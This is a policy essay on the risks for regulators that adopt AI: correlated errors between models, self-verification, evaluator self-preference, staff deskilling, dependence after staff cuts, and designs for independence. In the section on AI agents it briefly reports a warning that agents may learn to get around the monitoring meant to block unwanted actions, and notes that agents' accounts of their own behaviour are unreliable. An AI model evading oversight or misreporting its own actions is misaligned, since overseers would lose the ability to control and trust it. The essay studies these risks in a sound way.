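votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

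The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. A panel of nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven, so an official should be wary of treating agreement between models as confirmation.

Human experts also share errors, but apparently fewer than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it cites as typical for human forecasters.

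How much the models' failures overlap depends on the task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studied 67 models and found almost no multiple-choice questions that all of them got wrong, but some open-ended mathematics and coding problems that none of them solved. The same difference appeared when the same science questions were asked in both formats. A regulator's questions are usually open-ended ("is anything wrong with this trial?"), so the less encouraging open-ended results are probably the relevant ones.

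### What shared errors do to a review

Suppose a regulator receives 10,000 filings and 5% of them, or 500, contain a serious error. A reviewer who misses 10% of the errors lets through 50 bad filings, which is 0.5% of the total. A reviewer who shares the writer's blind spots and misses 60% lets through 300, or 3%.

The regulator might not notice the difference if it measures only overall accuracy. Suppose the first reviewer also wrongly objects to 950 of the 9,500 good filings, and the second to only 700. Each is then wrong about 1,000 filings in total, so both are 90% accurate. Managers might even prefer the second reviewer, because fewer honest applicants would face wrongful objections. The regulator would have to count missed errors separately to see that the second reviewer misses six times as many.

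A miss rate of 60% may sound extreme, but the experiments make it plausible. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are wrong together. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With error rates of 5% and 10%, a correlation of 0.38 gives the 3% in the example. Kohli measured 0.39. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims. In one measurement, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The table applies those two figures to the example, but only as a rough guide, because the correlations come from much simpler tasks than reviewing a filing.

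| Reviewing model | Its error rate | Correlation with the writer's errors | Filings let through with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors independent of the writer's | 10% | 0 | 0.5% |
| Same family as the writer | 10% | 0.36 | 2.9% |
| Different family | 10% | 0.26 | 2.2% |
| Same family, half the error rate | 5% | 0.36 | 2.0% |

Using a model from a different family helps, but on these figures using a better model from the same family helps slightly more. In the experiment itself, the benefit of mixing families was small and unreliable. By one method, both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of the false claims when they came from different families, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same family. By another method, the mixed pairs did slightly worse.

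The risk looks greatest when a model checks its own work. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge whether answers were correct. The models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. In a separate comparison, the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. Larger models working with text may do better.

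### Do models favour their own writing?

A reviewing model might also score a submission higher because of its style. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that models consistently preferred résumés they had written to equivalent ones written by people.

In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine models score them. The evaluators largely agreed on which models wrote the best letters, whatever the candidate's quality. In the worst pairing, about two of 25 strong candidates lost their place to weaker ones because of which model wrote their letter. Some evaluators also favoured their own letters, but one showed almost no such preference.

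Other researchers doubt that models favour their own text in particular. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. All five tended to choose the model-written text, but showed no detectable extra preference for their own. The reanalysis would very probably have detected an extra preference of five percentage points, but could have missed one of two or three. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies and attributed about 90% of the self-preference they had measured to evaluators being unsure of the answer.

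There is therefore better evidence that models share a preference for AI-written text than that each prefers its own. A shared preference would put applicants who write their own text at a disadvantage, and the regulator couldn't fix that by changing supplier. Giving the model more facts may help. Pagan and colleagues found that the advantage of the best-liked letters fell from 0.45 to 0.12 points on a ten-point scale when evaluators could also see the candidate's CV.

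### Losing the skill to judge

Athni worries that FDA reviewers will get worse at spotting errors if AI gathers the evidence for them. Athni offers no measurements, and the studies of doctors have conflicting results.

Deskilling would weaken a regulator's power over AI only if staff lost the skills that this power requires. A bank supervisor who no longer summarises board minutes may still be very good at testing a lender's credit model. Deskilling would matter more at an agency that requires firms to have a competent person check their AI. If the agency's staff have stopped doing such checks themselves, they will find it harder to tell whether a firm's reviewer checked thoroughly or just signed off.

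### Forbidding what one does oneself

A company that a regulator has penalised for careless use of AI could reply that the regulator is just as careless. This is a weak legal defence, since a company's duties don't lapse when its regulator neglects similar ones. But it could embarrass the regulator, and regulators depend on most firms complying voluntarily.

Using AI embarrasses a regulator mainly when the regulator uses it badly. If the FDA had tested Elsa the way it expects companies to test their models, it could tell those companies from experience which tests are worth doing. That would put it in a better position than an agency that had never used AI.

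A regulator that uses AI every day will find a complete ban on it harder to defend, but regulators and those they regulate have different jobs. An exam board can use calculators to add up marks and still ban students from using them in the exam.

A regulator also has an incentive not to monitor its own AI tool closely, because any error it records could help someone appeal against a decision. Reed and colleagues make a similar point about firms, which may avoid monitoring their AI closely because doing so produces evidence that others can use against them.

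### When there is no way back

Suppose an agency has 100 reviewers who close 1,000 cases a month. AI lets each of them close 25% more, so the government cuts the staff to 80, who still close 1,000. The agency then finds a serious fault in the tool and turns it off. The remaining staff can close only 800 cases a month, so the backlog grows by 200 a month. If it takes 18 months to hire and train 20 more people, the backlog will have grown by 3,600 cases.

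Managers who foresee this have a strong reason not to look too hard for faults. The problem extends to firms that use the same model, because an agency that declares the model unsafe for them will have to explain why it still uses it. Of the four less-tested claims, this one seems to me the most serious in principle, though no case described so far shows an agency suppressing a fault for this reason.

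The agency depends on the tool because it cut its staff. If it had kept all 100 reviewers and used the time saved for random checks and difficult cases, it could have turned off the tool and gone back to closing 1,000 cases a month. But governments often buy such tools to save money, and rising numbers of AI-written applications may use up the spare time anyway.

### The case for regulators using AI

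Regulators have never been fully independent of the firms they regulate. Drug companies run the trials of their own drugs, banks calculate many of their own risks, and regulators often hire outside experts who have worked for the industry. Regulators manage these dependencies by asking for raw data, inspecting sites and punishing firms that lie. They could treat AI suppliers much the same way. The comparison is weakest on second opinions, because a regulator can usually ask another expert who thinks differently, but a second AI model may well repeat the first one's mistake.

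Vaintrob argues that avoiding AI is itself dangerous. Without better compliance tools, AI companies and their systems might take increasingly important actions that regulators neither understand nor supervise. Waiting also makes it more likely that agencies will have to buy AI quickly after a crisis, with less time for testing and perhaps fewer suppliers to choose from. An agency that starts earlier can build expertise and find out what goes wrong while the stakes are lower.

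The adoption gap that Vaintrob described was large in early 2025, when private employers' job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI. It may since have narrowed in places. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that US agencies were adopting AI faster, but that a few large ones still accounted for most of the use. Vaintrob also concedes part of the opposing argument, that growing reliance on AI may weaken the government's oversight of AI companies.

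AI agents make the case for automated supervision stronger. Regulators traditionally investigate after something has gone wrong and then require firms to prevent a repeat. Reed and colleagues think this fails with agents, whose actions are hard to predict and whose explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable. One breach therefore reveals little about the next. They call it the obvious solution for the firm, or even the regulator, to monitor what agents do and block unwanted actions. But they also warn that agents may learn to get around the monitoring. (Microsoft, which sells AI agents, funded the research.)

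A forum of Britain's digital regulators said in April 2026 that agentic AI was outpacing existing oversight, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* reports that the forum discussed supervisory agents that could monitor compliance faster and on a larger scale than human inspectors can.

No team of inspectors could read every action of thousands of agents, so some automation is unavoidable, though not all of it has to be AI. If a bank's agent isn't allowed to pay out more than £10,000 without approval, ordinary software can enforce the limit, and that software won't have a language model's blind spots. But judging whether the agent gave a customer misleading advice probably does need AI or a great many people.

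An agency can also understand AI without depending on it. It could run a laboratory to test models and hire people who know how models fail, while its licensing staff continued to read applications themselves. Vaintrob's point about understanding AI companies supports having the laboratory, and only the point about speed and volume requires using AI in daily casework.

Finally, other public bodies could step in if a regulator became too attached to AI. Australia's Federal Court forced the government to admit that Robodebt's debts were invalid, and inspectors general and congressional auditors exposed the gaps in the US tax authority's AI records.

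Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* is less optimistic about these checks, arguing that legislatures often lack the access and capacity for oversight, and that once AI has replaced officials, nobody will be left to refuse or delay an unlawful order. The paper covers the military, intelligence agencies and police, where secrecy is greater and orders are more dangerous than at regulators. But officials also mattered in the welfare scandals, where written warnings from government lawyers later helped inquiries establish what the agencies had known.

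### What regulators have done so far

If using AI made regulators reluctant to limit it, some should by now have softened their rules or failed to enforce them. The evidence on whether they have is mixed and covers only a short period.

Australia's Fair Work Commission uses AI but still tightened its rules on AI-written documents in October 2026. The Commission keeps generative AI out of its decisions, which may have helped because it was not asking for more care than it takes itself. The main reason for the new rules was the very large number of applications it was receiving.

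In October 2026, Britain's FCA announced its plan to become an "agentic regulator". The next month, it set out what it expects of firms that use agents. Experience with its own tools may have informed those expectations or made them milder, and it isn't clear from the published plans which happened. The penalty the FCA chooses when a firm's agent harms customers will be a better test.

The FDA issued its draft guidance on companies' models five months before it launched Elsa, so Elsa can't have influenced the draft. If the final version recommends less testing, the reason would be worth investigating. The UK competition authority's shopping agent has led to investigations, but they concern pricing and sales practices, so they provide little evidence about limits on AI.

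The clearest example of loosened limits is a 2025 White House memo that dropped the government's duty to tell people when AI played a part in decisions against them. The government wanted to use more AI and relaxed a limit on its own use, though the change of administration also explains much of this.

Data protection authorities have set some of the firmest limits on AI. Reed and colleagues describe how Italy's authority temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023 for using personal data without a legal basis. Authorities in France, Britain, Italy and Greece acted against Clearview AI, which had collected more than three billion images of faces. The Dutch authority rejected the tax authority's defence that no human had personally decided to discriminate, and held that whoever deploys a system is responsible for it. These disputes were mainly about legal responsibility and the use of data, which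 lawyers can judge without an AI model of their own. This suggests that a regulator does not have to use AI to limit it, at least on legal questions.

None of these cases shows a regulator going easier on companies because it uses AI itself. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a regulator that quietly decides not to open an investigation leaves little for outsiders to find.

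### Designs that keep a regulator independent

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether adding a reviewer from a different supplier catches more errors. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing produced by one model. Two reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a strong model from another company found 56.7%. Two reviews by the other company's model did almost as well, so the gain may have come more from that model's ability than from its being different. A weaker outside model was no better than the original. This small, single-author study fits the finding that accuracy matters at least as much as variety.

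A regulator also has to know which model an applicant used before it can choose a different one for its review. Applicants use several models, and many don't say which. A disclosure rule could require them to name the model, and the agency could then review each filing with one the applicant didn't use. Having two suppliers costs more, but the second is also a backup if the first becomes unavailable.

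How staff question a model also affects whether they catch its errors. Jin and colleagues found that when they hid the proposed answer and asked the model to solve the problem again, it reproduced the original error 79% of the time. Asking about one visible difference between two possible answers worked better. This caught 24% of the wrong answers that models had accepted, but it also overturned 12% of the right ones.

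Gorbett and colleagues suggest another check that needs no expert. Staff ask a model separately about two statements that can't both be true, such as "more than 20% of patients left the trial" and "20% or fewer left the trial". If the model accepts both, it has made a mistake. The check misses the error if the model confidently accepts the false statement and rejects the true one.

To check whether staff are losing their skills, an agency could have each reviewer regularly assess a few files without AI, some of them with planted errors. Suppose 20 reviewers each assess two files with planted errors a month, or 480 a year in total. If the share of errors they found fell from 80% one year to 70% the next, the agency could be fairly sure that skills were slipping, since chance would rarely move the figure by more than about five or six points. It couldn't judge individuals this way, because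 with only 24 files each, chance could account for a change of 25 points.

At half a day per file, this takes each reviewer 12 working days a year, roughly 5% of their time. Besides measuring reviewers' skill, the agency can run the AI on the same files to see which errors people catch and the model misses, and whether AI-written filings tend to contain those errors.

A plan to return to manual work is worth little until someone has tested it. The agency could turn off the tool in one office for a week each year and measure how many cases the staff close and how many errors they make. It also needs to decide in advance which cases can wait. In the earlier example, 80 reviewers could close 800 cases a month without AI. If only 300 of the 1,000 new cases are urgent, the agency could turn off the tool and still handle all of those and 500 of the other 700, though the remaining 200 would be delayed.

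A second AI supplier is a good fallback if the first goes bankrupt or falls out with the government, but a poor one if the agency finds that language models in general can't do the job reliably. Vaintrob also suggests preparing emergency teams of AI experts who could join the government in a crisis, which would help an agency that has lost its own experts.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) set out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* how licensed outside bodies could test AI. They want each finding to apply only to a particular version of a system in a particular use, with a new assessment when the system changes. They would also separate those who pay for an evaluation from those who carry it out, since an evaluator that depends on its client for money has a reason to be lenient. They work at organisations that promote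 or carry out such evaluations, so they have a stake in the idea.

American states have begun to legislate for outside evaluators of AI, mostly with developers in mind. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations earn official recognition as evaluators but doesn't require anyone to use them. Illinois will require large developers to have an annual audit from 2028. Kalkar and colleagues want outside evaluation to also cover organisations that adopt AI, which could reasonably include regulators.

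Many countries already have a public auditor that answers to parliament, which solves the problem of who pays. To audit a regulator's AI, it would need the prompts, the logs and a sample of the original files. An auditor that uses the same model as the regulator could miss the same errors, so people should read some of the files in full before they see any model's output about them.
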